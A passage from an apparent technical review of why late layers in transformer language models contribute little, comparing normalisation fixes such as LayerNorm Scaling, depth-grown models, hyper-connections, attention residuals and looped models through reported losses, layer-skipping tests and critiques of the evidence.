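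So where normalisation is placed affects which layers matter. But the Post-LN model was no better at predicting text, with a perplexity of 26.95 against 26.73 for Pre-LN (lower is better). Post-LN seems to have moved the expendable layers from the top of the stack to the bottom without making better use of the stack as a whole. Larger Post-LN models failed to train under the same settings.

*When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) adds a test that varied only the number of layers, from 12 to 32. In the deeper Pre-LN models, the variance at the last layer was higher and the layers were less effective. Sun and colleagues would predict this, but it doesn't show that the higher variance made the layers less effective, because each layer would also matter less in a deeper model if layers work by averaging.

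### Shrinking what later layers read

Sun and colleagues propose a fix called LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the normalised input of each block by a factor that depends on its layer number:

```
input of a block in layer l  =  Norm( stream ) × 1/√l
```

Scaling down a layer's input scales down its output, and the late layers already seemed too weak. But the idea is that if all the layers write less, the stream stays shorter, so a vector of a given length turns it more. Suppose a layer's output is proportional to its input, so that layer l writes a vector of length 1/√l instead of 1. The expected squared length of the stream at layer 80 is then 1 + (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/79), or about 6, so its length is about 2.4 instead of 8.9. A vector of length 1 would turn this stream by 22 degrees instead of 6.

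At the start of training, however, layer 80 writes a vector of length 0.11, which is about 5% of the stream's length, compared with 11% without scaling. The fix therefore gives late layers more room to become influential if training enlarges their outputs, but it doesn't make them more influential at first. The training curves for a 7-billion-parameter model are consistent with this, since the scaled version learned slightly more slowly at first and then overtook the standard one.

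The scaling limits the stream's growth. In the 130-million-parameter model, the variance at the final layer rose as high as 175 during 10,000 training steps with standard Pre-LN, and to about 25 with scaling. Removing a late layer also hurt performance more in the scaled model than in the standard one. The table shows the perplexities Sun and colleagues report.

| Model | Training tokens | Pre-LN | With LayerNorm Scaling |
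|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA design, 130 million parameters | 2.2 billion | 26.73 | 25.76 |
| LLaMA design, 250 million | 3.9 billion | 21.92 | 20.35 |
| LLaMA design, 350 million | 6.0 billion | 19.58 | 18.20 |
| LLaMA design, 1 billion | 8.9 billion | 17.02 | 15.71 |
| Qwen2.5 design, 0.5 billion | 6 billion | 20.62 | 19.57 |

In the 7-billion-parameter model, the loss fell from 2.69 to 2.50, a large gain for such a simple change. But that model trained on only 20 billion tokens, about three per parameter, while a common rule of thumb is about twenty. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how quickly the model learns early in training than of the loss it would eventually reach.

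### Whether the fix puts late layers to work

Later experiments found smaller gains. Grigorev (2026), in *IMU-1*, tested LayerNorm Scaling on its own in an 8-layer model with 70 million parameters, and it lowered training loss by 0.36%, from 3.247 to 3.235. He suggests that the effect may be larger in deeper models, which is plausible because the scaling factor shrinks with depth and falls only to 1/√8, or 0.35, in an 8-layer model.

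Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, tested the scaling in deeper models with much more training. They trained a 32-layer model with 360 million parameters on 200 billion tokens, and a 24-layer model with 1.7 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens. The scaling changed the loss on held-out text from 2.18 to 2.16 in the smaller model and from 1.96 to 1.97 in the larger one.

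The scaled models also made less use of their late layers than the standard ones, although the fix is meant to increase that use. Their depth scores were lower, and their tuned lens predictions came close to the final ones at earlier layers. Skipping a late layer had less effect on the layers above it.

Kapl and colleagues suggest that the disagreement comes from scale, because the benefits of LayerNorm Scaling diminished in their larger model. Parameter count can't be the whole explanation, since Sun and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters. The amount of training differs more, as Kapl and colleagues trained their larger model on about 235 tokens per parameter, around eighty times as many as for the 7-billion-parameter model. LayerNorm Scaling may mainly speed up early learning, but neither paper tests this directly.

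*LayerRoPE* (2026) extends the comparison to 512 layers. Standard Pre-LN models stopped improving after 256 layers and got worse at 512, whereas models with LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96. Scaled models still broke down with depth when each method used its own best learning rate. The paper proposes a competing method, which beat all the others at every depth, so an independent replication would be useful. Still, if growth of the residual stream were the main limit on very deep models, it is hard to see why LayerNorm Scaling would fail at a much shallower depth than the standard design.

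### Starting values and learning rates that depend on depth

Developers can also limit the growth by making the initial weights smaller in deeper models. Sun and colleagues compared LayerNorm Scaling with several such methods. The table gives perplexity for two model sizes.

| Method | What it does | 130 million parameters | 250 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-LN | No adjustment | 26.73 | 21.92 |
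| LayerScale | Multiplies each entry of a block's output by a learned factor that starts very small | 27.93 | 23.45 |
| SkipInit | Multiplies each block's output by one learned factor that starts at 1/√L | 27.41 | 22.29 |
| Depth-scaled initialisation | Shrinks the initial weights of layer l by 1/√(2l) | 26.95 | 21.50 |
| Scaled initialisation | Shrinks the initial feed-forward weights of all layers by 1/√(2L) | 26.04 | 20.98 |
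| LayerNorm Scaling | Shrinks the normalised input of layer l by 1/√l throughout training | 25.76 | 20.35 |

Scaled initialisation alone gave about 70% of the improvement that LayerNorm Scaling gave in the smaller model, and 60% in the larger one. It did not stop the variance from growing in the later layers during training, so most of the gain is available without controlling the growth that is supposed to be the problem. Combining the two methods gave slightly worse results than LayerNorm Scaling alone, and Sun and colleagues advise against it.

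*Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes a large model that normalises each block's output as well as its input, with gains that start at values inversely proportional to the number of layers. This design was meant to keep training stable. The paper shows that developers use such starting values in large models, but not that these values change what the late layers do.

Deeper models may also need a lower learning rate. Suppose one training step changes every layer's output by 0.01 in the same direction, one that lowers the loss. The changes add up to 0.16 in a model with 16 layers and 0.64 in one with 64, so a learning rate that suits the shallow model may overshoot in the deep one. Lowering the rate for the whole model prevents this, but then each layer learns less at every step.

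Multiplying every contribution by 1/√L keeps the stream from being longer in deeper models at the start of training, when the contributions are random, because the length of a sum of independent vectors grows in proportion to √L. But the coordinated changes add up in proportion to L, so the combined step still grows with depth, from 0.04 with 16 layers to 0.08 with 64. Multiplying by 1/L instead keeps the combined step at 0.01 for any depth.

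CompleteP, a method for adapting a model's training to its depth, is meant to solve this problem. According to Kapl and colleagues, it lets settings tuned at one depth work at another, which makes very deep models cheaper to train. They did not train a model with it, so their experiments can't show whether it changes how a model uses its late layers.

### Predicting unpredictable text

A language model normally learns to predict every token in its training text, including tokens it has no way to work out. Csordás and colleagues suspected that this might explain why models use a fixed number of layers for every step of a problem. In an arithmetic example, the answer follows from the question, but the question is largely arbitrary, so the best a model can do when predicting the question is to give each possible number the right probability. If late layers are used to match these probabilities,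 they may have little capacity left to extend a calculation.

To test this, Csordás and colleagues trained models with 244 million parameters on the arithmetic part of the DeepMind Math dataset. One group learned to predict both the questions and the answers, and the other only the answers.

The researchers used two designs, a standard transformer and a mixture-of-experts universal transformer (MoEUT). A universal transformer loops, applying the same layers repeatedly. A mixture of experts has a pool of subnetworks, and each token uses a few of them. Looping could help with multi-step problems because anything the model learns for an early step is also available for later ones.

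All four models did well on problems like those in training. They differed on multiplication and division problems that were longer than those in training:

| | Trained to predict questions and answers | Trained to predict answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 41% | 48% |
| MoEUT | 36% | 63% |

Csordás and colleagues also used residual erasure on four examples to see up to which layer each token stayed important. The models that didn't have to predict questions used more of their layers to work out the answer. MoEUT did so even when it had to predict the questions, though the effect was stronger when it didn't.

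Models that used more of their depth did not always score higher. When both designs were trained to predict the questions, MoEUT used more of its depth than the standard transformer but scored five points lower on the longer problems. MoEUT did better only with the other objective, so the gain seems to depend on the combination of architecture and objective.

Dropping the questions also increases the answer's share of the loss. If an example has 20 question tokens and 5 answer tokens, the answer makes up a fifth of the loss when the model predicts everything and all of it when the model predicts only the answer. The models may have learned arithmetic better because their training concentrated on it, rather than because late layers were free to do other work. The evidence is also narrow, covering four examples and one dataset, and Csordás and colleagues note that this part of their work relies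 on inspecting individual models by hand.

All four models trained from scratch, including the standard transformer that predicted everything, used later layers for later steps in the calculation. This may be the most informative result, because it shows that neither the usual architecture nor the usual objective prevents such use of depth, at least in small models trained only on arithmetic. The mixture of training data might therefore matter as much as the objective, which would fit Allen-Zhu's explanation for why his models failed at two-hop questions.

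If so, later training on arithmetic might change how a model uses its layers. Csordás and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on the same dataset, but the way it used its layers changed little, even when they trained it only on the answers, as they had with some of the models trained from scratch. They conclude that fine-tuning might not be enough to fundamentally change a pretrained model's behaviour.

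That may be too pessimistic as a general conclusion. Curth and colleagues' fully fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models learned to use more layers for longer family stories, though they lost their general language ability. The two experiments used different models, tasks and measures, so it is unclear why one changed the use of depth and the other hardly did.

### Growing a model layer by layer

Instead of training all the layers from the beginning, a developer can start with a shallow model and add layers as training proceeds. MIDAS, which Saunshi, Karp and colleagues proposed in 2024, starts with a small block of layers and repeatedly inserts a copy of the middle block. The copy includes the weights and the optimiser's record of recent updates, so the new layers start out identical to the old ones and then diverge. Kapl and colleagues compared MIDAS with their own variant, LIDAS, which copies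 the layers around the exact middle of the stack. With blocks of four layers, growing from 8 layers to 12 looks like this, with the copied layers in brackets:

```
before:   1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8
MIDAS:    1 2 3 4 [1 2 3 4] 5 6 7 8
LIDAS:    1 2 3 4 5 6 [3 4 5 6] 7 8
```

The model grows to 24 layers in six stages, each longer than the one before. It trains for about 8,000 steps with 4 layers and about 49,000 with all 24, followed by a final 30,000 steps at full depth while the learning rate falls. Because the early stages train fewer layers, the grown models used about 77% as much compute as a model trained at full depth throughout.

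In the 1.7-billion-parameter models, growing changed how the models used their late layers. On a task that requires looking up a variable's value, the standard model almost reached its final accuracy by layer 18 of 24, while the grown models kept improving until the last layer. The grown models also had higher depth scores on MATH and MQuAKE, and skipping their late layers did more damage. Results for the 360-million-parameter models were more mixed, and on MQuAKE only MIDAS scored higher than the standard model.

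The grown models also had a repeating structure. In the middle of the network, the third layer of each block of four read the outputs of almost all previous layers, and the attention sublayer in the fourth made the largest contribution. Skipping the second layer of a block disrupted later computation the most. Reversing the order of four consecutive layers badly damaged performance, especially when the four spanned a boundary between blocks. These results suggest that each block carries out short chains of steps that depend on one another.

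It is harder to tell whether one block builds on another. Kapl and colleagues could swap neighbouring blocks of four layers in grown models with a relatively small loss in accuracy, while the standard model lost much more. This doesn't suggest that the blocks are independent, as it usually would, because blocks in a grown model begin as copies and their weights remain similar. The swapping test can't distinguish independent blocks from a repeated computation in which each round uses the result of the one before. For example, if two copies of a block both double a number, they turn 3 into 6 and then 12. Swapping them still gives 12, although the second copy needs the first one's result. Kapl and colleagues favour an interpretation close to repetition and compare grown models to looped ones.

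### What the reasoning scores show

The table gives results for the 1.7-billion-parameter models. Maths scores are the average accuracy on three sets of word problems. The simple tasks are copying a word from a repeated sequence and looking up a variable's value. The last two columns show scores after further training on mathematical web pages.

| Model | Held-out loss | Maths problems | Simple tasks | Maths problems, after maths training | Simple tasks, after maths training |
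|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.96 | 13.8% | 34.8% | 23.3% | 42.8% |
| LayerNorm Scaling | 1.97 | 11.0% | 44.4% | 17.8% | 50.6% |
| MIDAS | 1.97 | 16.1% | 40.9% | 24.0% | 55.5% |
| LIDAS | 1.96 | 18.6% | 47.3% | 24.6% | 53.0% |

The grown models did better than the standard one on both kinds of task, at about the same loss on ordinary text. However, the simple tasks need little serial computation. Looking up a variable's value in a short list takes one retrieval, so a higher score there isn't evidence of longer chains of computation. The maths problems come closer to testing this. The grown models led by two to five points on those, but by only about one after the extra maths training.

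LayerNorm Scaling scored higher than MIDAS on the simple tasks before the maths training, even though the same study found that it used its late layers less than the standard model did. Some gains on these benchmarks must therefore come from something other than better use of depth.

Kapl and colleagues trained the smaller models again with a different random seed. After maths training, MIDAS beat the standard model on the maths problems by 5.3 points with the first seed but by only 0.6 with the second. LIDAS was ahead by 4.2 points with the first seed and 2.6 with the second. On the simple tasks, LIDAS kept a clear lead with both seeds. The 1.7-billion-parameter models were each trained only once, so differences of two or three points on the maths problems are not reliable.

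### Causes that are hard to pull apart

The grown models had the same Pre-LN design, objective and data as the standard model, but their late layers did more. So a growing residual stream and the need to predict every token are not enough on their own to make the second half of a model expendable. Growing also increased the use of depth in models with LayerNorm Scaling, which suggests that the effect of the schedule doesn't depend on how the stream grows. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model with scaling, LIDAS raised the score on the maths problems from 11.0% to 17.3% but left the score on the simple tasks about the same.

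But growing a model changes several things at once. The new layers start from trained weights, the model spends its early training at a shallow depth, and the layers added last have had less time to diverge from the layers they copied. A test that added new layers with random weights on the same schedule would show how much the copying matters. A grown model's late layers may also be indispensable because a copy near the top now does an early layer's job, and not because the late layers do more useful work.

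The effect of weight decay is also hard to separate from the growth of the stream. Csordás and colleagues' explanation needs both, because the stream has to grow and weight decay has to stop the late layers from keeping up. Testing it would require training the same model with and without weight decay and repeating the layer-skipping test. Franke and colleagues' alternative design needs no weight decay and keeps the stream at a bounded length, and they report that it reaches the same loss up to 40% faster. Because the design changes both factors, along with others, the gain can't be credited to either.

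The evidence on the training objective has a similar problem, because the arithmetic models differ from Llama in size, training text and training length, as well as in whether they had to predict the questions. The results show that a standard transformer can learn to use later layers for later steps, but they don't show which of these differences keeps a general-purpose model from doing so.

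## Designs that change what extra layers do

LayerNorm Scaling and gradual growth keep a single residual stream for each token. Two newer designs replace that stream. Hyper-connections give each token several streams and learn how to mix them, while attention residuals let each layer read a weighted mixture of all earlier outputs. Looped models instead run the same layers several times.

### Several streams for each token

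Write F for an attention or feed-forward block. The standard Pre-LN update is

```
h  ←  h + F( Norm(h) )
```

Each block reads the sum of everything earlier blocks wrote, all with a weight of 1. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper-Connections*, replaced h with n streams, s1 to sn, each as long as the original. Each block then works as follows:

```
read       x       =  r1·s1 + … + rn·sn
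compute    y       =  F( Norm(x) )
update     new si  =  mi1·s1 + … + min·sn + wi·y       for each stream i
```

The reading weights r, mixing weights m and writing weights w are learned, and in the version that worked best they also depend on the token. After the last layer, the model sums the streams. Training starts from an arrangement equivalent to Pre-LN, in which all the streams hold the same vector, each block reads one stream and writes to all of them, and the streams do not mix.

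Separate streams could make it easier for a later layer to read an earlier result. Suppose layer 5 writes an intermediate result only into stream 1, and layers 6 to 20 read and write only stream 2. Layer 21 can then read the result from stream 1 without the outputs of layers 6 to 20 mixed in. In a single stream, the result would still be there, but as a small part of a much longer vector.

The same weights can also make layers work in parallel. In this example, layer 6 does not receive layer 5's output, so the two could run at the same time. Hyper-connections let a model learn either arrangement, so they could shorten or lengthen a chain of dependent steps.

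Zhu and colleagues tested the design on one-billion-parameter models trained on 500 billion tokens. Loss on held-out text was 2.811 for Pre-LN, 2.781 with four streams and 2.778 with eight. A single stream with learned weights did slightly worse than Pre-LN, at 2.819, so the gain seems to need separate streams. They also found that the inputs of neighbouring layers were much less alike than in the Pre-LN model, and suggest that each layer has more impact. This is weak evidence for more impact, because neighbouring layers can read different streams even if neither builds on the other.

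### A weighted choice among earlier outputs

Attention residuals, which the team behind the Kimi models introduced in 2026, remove the running sum. Each block has its own learned query vector q, which scores the token's starting vector v(0) and the output v(i) of every earlier block. The scores become weights that sum to 1. *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the rule for block k as:

```
score(i)   =  q · Norm( v(i) )
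weight(i)  =  e^score(i) / ( e^score(0) + … + e^score(k−1) )
input      =  weight(0)·v(0) + … + weight(k−1)·v(k−1)
```

The query is the same for every token, but the stored outputs differ, so the weights do too.

Suppose a block receives 80 earlier outputs, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. A Pre-LN model adds them, which gives a vector of length 8.9, and each output supplies an eightieth of its squared length. With attention residuals, if one output scores 5 points higher than the rest, its weight is about 0.65. The other 79 get about 0.004 each, and because they are at right angles, their weighted sum has a length of only about 0.04. After normalisation, the block's input is almost entirely the highest-scoring output.

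This removes the dilution that a growing stream causes, but it costs memory. As *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) points out, the model has to keep all the earlier outputs at full size. For a 32-layer model that means 65 vectors per token by the end of the stack, two for each layer plus the starting vector. A cheaper version, Block AttnRes, adds up the outputs within groups of consecutive layers and stores only the sum of each group. (I.e. "block" here means a group of outputs, so the rest of this section calls it the grouped version.)

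### Trading width for depth

Each of these designs came with its own training recipe, so the published gains are hard to compare. Wang and colleagues trained ten designs under one recipe in September 2026. They fixed the size at about 400 million parameters and traded width for depth, from 16 layers of width 1,216 to 70 layers of width 640. Every model saw about 8 billion tokens of educational web text. For each design they tried four peak learning rates and kept the best, which was the same at every depth. This answers the main doubt about Fahim and Karim's results, that a learning rate suited to shallow models may not suit deep ones.

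| Design | What it changes | Loss as layers replace width, 16 to 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-LN | The standard design | Rises from 2.759 to 2.782 |
| Sandwich-LN | Normalises each block's output as well as its input | Weak or uneven trend |
| LayerNorm Scaling | Shrinks the normalised input by 1/√l | Weak or uneven trend |
| DeepNorm | Enlarges the stream, adds the block's output, then normalises the sum | Weak or uneven trend |
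| KEEL | Does the same with a larger factor, and normalises the block's input too | Weak or uneven trend |
| MoDA | Lets attention also read what earlier layers stored for the same token | Weak or uneven trend |
| Hyper-connections | Four streams with free mixing | Falls from 2.729 to 2.699 |
| Constrained hyper-connections (mHC) | Four streams with restricted mixing | Lowest at 24 layers |
| Full attention residuals | Reads a mixture of all earlier outputs | Falls from 2.751 to 2.718 |
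| Grouped attention residuals | Reads a mixture of group sums | Lowest at 20 layers (2.715), 2.730 at 32 |

Only Pre-LN, hyper-connections and full attention residuals went on to 42 and 70 layers. The latter two kept improving up to 70.

At 16 layers, the loss is 0.030 lower with hyper-connections than with Pre-LN, and only 0.008 lower with attention residuals. At 32 layers the gaps are 0.083 and 0.064. So part of the advantage of hyper-connections doesn't depend on depth, while nearly all of the advantage of attention residuals appears as layers are added. The largest of these gaps is only about 3% of the loss. The standard deviation between random seeds was up to 0.016 in the small models of *LayerRoPE*, about half the change with depth here, so the steady trends across several depths are more convincing than any single comparison.

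Shallow models perform better with Pre-LN, which is consistent with Liu and Gore's estimate that the best width is about 64 times the number of layers. The 16-layer model has a width-to-depth ratio of 76, and loss changes by less than 1% when the ratio falls to 28.

At a fixed total size, deeper models are narrower, so their token lookup and output layer are smaller and more parameters are left for their layers, 345 million at 70 layers against 284 million at 16. Wang and colleagues ran a second set of models with the layers held at about 300 million parameters. Models with hyper-connections or full attention residuals still improved with depth, even though their total size shrank.

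The deeper models with these two designs also assigned higher probability to reference texts in science, maths and, less clearly, coding. In this test the model predicts each token from the correct preceding text, so the results don't show whether it could have produced a solution on its own.

The trend could also arise without longer chains of computation. A narrow Pre-LN model can carry little information in its residual stream, which is one reason trading width for depth hurts it. Hyper-connections ease this limit because four streams of width 640 hold 2,560 numbers per token, and DeepSeek's developers describe the design as separating the width of the stream from the width of the layers. Attention residuals store every layer's output separately. Either design could therefore reduce the harm from being narrow rather than make depth more useful, and we can't tell which from the validation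 losses.

MoDA is a useful contrast, since it also gives layers direct access to earlier ones but behaved much like Pre-LN. It keeps the single additive stream and adds the access only in the attention blocks, so access on its own doesn't seem to be enough. (It also added about 48 million parameters at 24 layers, so its size wasn't quite matched.)

### Dependence between layers, and what it can show

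Wang and colleagues then looked for signs that the extra layers do more by comparing the direction of the residual state after each layer with its direction after every later layer. The states become broadly similar with depth in Pre-LN and the normalisation variants, but with hyper-connections and attention residuals they keep changing, by amounts that vary from layer to layer.

This mostly reflects how the designs work. Running sums after neighbouring layers share nearly all their terms, so they must be similar, but mixtures can differ a lot. If one layer takes its input mainly from layer 3 and the next mainly from layer 7, their inputs point in different directions, though neither layer has computed anything new. Wang and colleagues also used the same learning rate for every design in this comparison, and they note that the rate strongly affects the result.

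Their layer-skipping test is better evidence because it measures dependence, with the same ratio that Csordás and colleagues used. To leave out the earliest layers, which matter in almost every design, they counted only pairs in the last three quarters of the stack. They also swapped pairs of layers and measured the relative change in loss. For the 32-layer models:

| | Pre-LN | Hyper-connections | Full attention residuals |
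|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs where skipping one layer changes the other's update by more than 0.45 | about 1% | about 7% | about 16% |
| Pairs where swapping the layers changes the loss by more than 15% | about 8% | about 35% | about 46% |

Later layers in the two newer designs depend more on each other, and their order matters more. Composition requires both, and they count against the idea that these layers all do the same job. But the percentages of dependent pairs don't show how long the chains are. The last 24 layers of a 32-layer model form 276 pairs. If one layer writes a result that the other 23 all read directly, 23 pairs are dependent, or about 8%, and the longest chain is two layers long. If seven layers each build on the one before, they form a seven-layer chain with 21 dependent pairs, which is also about 8%.

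The measurements also make the new designs look better for reasons that have little to do with computation. With attention residuals, each layer reads its own weighted mixture of stored outputs, so the state can change between layers because the weights differ as well as because a layer has computed something new. A layer with its own weights may also work in only one position, in which case swapping it with another layer would do damage even if it doesn't use that layer's output.

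Other tests by the same group gave less clear results. Removing single layers from the hyper-connection model had much the same effect as in Pre-LN. Removing the first layer did large damage, and removing most of the later ones did little. Its logit lens predictions also approached the final answer smoothly, as in Pre-LN, though they started further away. Only the model with attention residuals differed from Pre-LN on both tests. It was sensitive to the removal of many more layers, especially the first and last, and its predictions moved both towards and away from the final answer.

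I think this is good evidence of stronger dependence between late layers, particularly with attention residuals, but weak evidence of longer chains of dependent steps. Showing composition would require testing models on problems that differ only in the number of those steps, such as the family stories Curth and colleagues used, and nobody in this comparison did that.

### Cheaper variants and larger models

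Plain hyper-connections can be unstable. If mixing enlarges the streams by 5% at each block, 160 blocks enlarge them by a factor of about 2,500. The constrained version, mHC, therefore requires the mixing weights to be non-negative, with each row and column summing to 1, so that mixing cannot enlarge the streams overall.

Repeated mixing of this kind also makes the streams alike. If two streams hold 10 and 0, and in each round each keeps 80% of its own value and takes 20% of the other's, they become 8 and 2, then 6.8 and 3.2. The gap shrinks by 40% each round, and less than 1% of it is left after ten. Wang and colleagues found that, after all the mixing, about 1.4 to 1.7 of the four streams remained effectively distinct with the constraint and 2.5 to 2.8 without it. They suggest that this is why the constrained version stops gaining from depth.

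Most of the benefit may come from reading and writing separate streams rather than from mixing them freely, which partly undoes the separation. *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (2026) cites earlier work in which removing the mixing step largely preserved model quality.

The grouped version of attention residuals has a different problem, which is that its early layers did not build on one another. The models gave almost no weight to the running sum of the current group, so each of these layers reread the token's starting vector. This happened in 2 layers of the 16-layer model, 5 of the 24-layer model and 8 of the 32-layer model, and it may explain why the design stopped benefiting from more layers.

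With full attention residuals, deeper shapes did better at every size tested from 200 million to 500 million parameters, and at 1.6 billion. With hyper-connections, deeper shapes also did better at the smaller sizes, but one 500-million-parameter run, the shallowest and widest, broke down when its gradients exploded. At 1.6 billion parameters, hyper-connection models with 28, 40 and 54 layers showed no clear improvement with depth. Wang and colleagues think the design needs finer tuning as models grow. The 1.6-billion-parameter runs all used one standard learning rate, a quarter of the best rate for these designs at 400 million, so they don't show how a tuned model would perform.

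### What the extra depth costs

Deeper, narrower models need more computation and memory to run than shallower, wider ones with the same number of parameters. Processing a 4,096-token text took about 3.0 trillion operations with 16 layers and 4.4 trillion with 70. The attention cache, which lets a model avoid reprocessing earlier tokens, grows with width times layers. That product more than doubled, from about 19,500 in the shallowest model to 44,800 in the deepest. These increases also apply to Pre-LN.

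The new designs add little arithmetic. By the formulas in Wang and colleagues' appendix, the overhead at 70 layers is about 2% for attention residuals and under 1% for hyper-connections. Measured memory use and GPU time were much less favourable. Attention residuals had the highest peak memory and hyper-connections took the most GPU time, partly because hardware is less efficient at many small matrix multiplications in sequence than at a few large ones. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that a naive implementation of full attention residuals triples the memory for saved intermediate results during training, although recomputing some of them avoids this.

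### What developers have adopted

Wang and colleagues say that Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 use related designs. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's own report, confirms that both V4 models, with 284 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters, use constrained hyper-connections. The developers write that training with unconstrained hyper-connections was often numerically unstable when they stacked many layers.

Second-hand evidence suggests that Kimi K3 uses the grouped version of attention residuals, since Wang and colleagues took their setting of about eight groups from K3's report. The developers of AliceAI, an 80-billion-parameter model, say they use the same version, with four layers to a group.

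Developers of large models have chosen the variants that need less compute or are more stable, and these stopped gaining from depth in the controlled comparison. They still beat Pre-LN at most depths, so developers have reasons to adopt them other than making a model deeper. Their use in large models therefore doesn't show that the extra layers compute anything new.

### Up to 512 layers at a fixed width

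*LayerRoPE*, from October 2026, keeps the single stream and changes the gains on each block's normalised input. A standard model has a separate gain vector for each normalisation step in each layer. LayerRoPE uses a shared vector g and adjusts it by layer number, both for what a block reads and for what it writes:

```
gain in layer l  =  e^a · (l+1)^b · rotate( g, by an angle that depends on l )
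```

The numbers a and b are learned. In the main experiments b starts at −0.5, so at the start of training the size of the gain falls with depth as it does in LayerNorm Scaling. After training, the blocks read less from the stream but write more to it. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the final variance of the stream was 4 times as large as with Pre-LN and 14 times as large as with LayerNorm Scaling, yet the loss was lower than with either. This counts against the view that growth of the stream makes late layers weak. The model had only 24 layers, so the method's benefit isn't specific to very deep models.

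The runs with up to 512 layers kept the width at 128, so the number of parameters grew from 17.8 million at 48 layers to 111.1 million at 512. The improvement in loss therefore partly reflects a larger model. It doesn't show that depth is a better use of parameters than width, which the 400-million-parameter comparison tested. All the runs trained on the same 2.6 billion tokens, so the deeper models had fewer tokens per parameter, about 23 at 512 layers compared with 146 at 48.

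The failures of the other methods are more informative than LayerRoPE's success. A 512-layer Pre-LN model has about twice the parameters of a 256-layer one, so a higher loss means that training failed to use the extra parameters. LayerRoPE appears to solve that training problem, at least in very narrow models. But it was compared only with normalisation variants, not with hyper-connections or attention residuals. No experiment skipped or swapped layers in the 512-layer models, so it is unknown whether their late layers build on each other.

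### Running the same layers again

A looped model stores K layers and runs the whole stack R times, feeding the output of each round into the next:

```
for round 1 to R:
    for layer 1 to K:
        h  ←  Layer_k( h )        with the same weights in every round
```

With 12 layers and 7 rounds, a token passes through 84 layers, but the model stores the weights of only 12. As with MoEUT, this could help multi-step reasoning because every round can use all the knowledge stored in the layers, so a bridge entity that appears late may still be available for the next lookup.

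In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), Geiping and colleagues trained a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters on 800 billion tokens. They could choose the number of rounds when running it, and more rounds greatly improved its performance on reasoning tasks, without special training data or written reasoning. They call the model a proof of concept and trained only one at this scale.

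*LoopCoder-v2* (2026) describes how extra rounds increase compute, delay and memory use. With up to 50 rounds, the 3.5-billion-parameter model uses about as much compute as a 50-billion-parameter one. The rounds have to run one after another, so each adds delay, and a standard implementation stores a separate attention cache for every round.

Looped models are also harder to train. *DeepLoop* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to shared weights. Suppose seven separate layers each change their output by 0.01 in a training step, all in the same direction, for a total change of 0.07. If one layer runs seven times instead, its weights collect all seven updates, so its output changes by 0.07 on each run, for a total of 0.49. In the worst case, a model that loops R times has a total change R times larger than an ordinary model of the same depth.

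Their remedy multiplies the stream by √(2N) before adding a block's output, where N = K × R, and scales the block's initial weights by 1/√(8N). For 84 layers in total, those factors are about 13 and 0.04. A normalisation step then restores the stream's size. The table shows the validation loss after 50 billion tokens for models trained with different numbers of rounds, with one run per setting.

| Stored layers and width | Method | 1 round | 3 rounds | 5 rounds | 7 rounds |
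|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 layers, width 768 | Looped Pre-LN | 2.863 | 2.808 | 2.791 | 2.770 |
| 12 layers, width 768 | DeepLoop | 2.863 | 2.792 | 2.768 | 2.751 |
| 24 layers, width 1,024 | Looped Pre-LN | 2.625 | 2.578 | 2.564 | 2.556 |
| 24 layers, width 1,024 | DeepLoop | 2.626 | 2.563 | 2.544 | 2.528 |

Loss falls with every increase in rounds, and most of the drop comes from going from one round to three. The scaling helps only when the model loops, as the argument implies, although the two methods also place their normalisation differently.

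Looping reduces the number of parameters but not the compute. Running the smaller model for seven rounds takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as running the larger one once, and its loss is higher (2.751 against 2.626). A developer who isn't limited by memory would get a lower average loss by storing more layers and making them wider.

The looped models in *LayerRoPE* support the same conclusion. They use Parcae, a design by Prairie and colleagues that loops only the middle layers. The 770-million-parameter model stores 18 layers and runs the middle six eight times, for 60 layer runs in total. It reached a perplexity of 12.49, compared with 12.80 for an ordinary model of the same size. The gap was wider in smaller models (18.66 against 20.28 at 140 million parameters). Adding LayerRoPE's gains lowered perplexity further at every size.

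### Whether harder inputs need more rounds

*LoopCoder-v2* describes the idea that a model could run more rounds on harder inputs as a central motivation for this research, but little direct evidence supports it. Geiping and colleagues report that their model's state settles at different speeds in different contexts. This variation is a precondition for adjusting the number of rounds, but it doesn't establish that some inputs settle more slowly because they need more steps.

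Li and colleagues don't separate easy inputs from hard ones, but they do test on two sets of school science questions, ARC-Easy and the harder ARC-Challenge. Going from one round to seven, the larger DeepLoop model gained 4.6 points on ARC-Easy (65.1% to 69.7%) and 3.3 points on ARC-Challenge (29.9% to 33.1%). This is the opposite of what we would expect if extra rounds helped more on harder questions. But these questions are hard largely because of the knowledge they require, so the results are weak evidence about chains of reasoning.

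Li and colleagues also applied their scaling to the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a small looped network for visual puzzles. On 400 puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, its accuracy with two attempts rose from 36.5% to 39.75%. Both versions ran the same number of rounds, so the result is evidence that the scaling helps train looped networks, not that they need more rounds.

The graph-reasoning model described earlier is still the clearest example of a link between rounds and steps, since it needed at least one round per hop. But its attention mask forced this. When all the links are in the prompt, an ordinary looped model could learn pointer doubling, which doubles the number of links followed with each round. Even a model that composes perfectly might then need only slightly more rounds for much longer chains.
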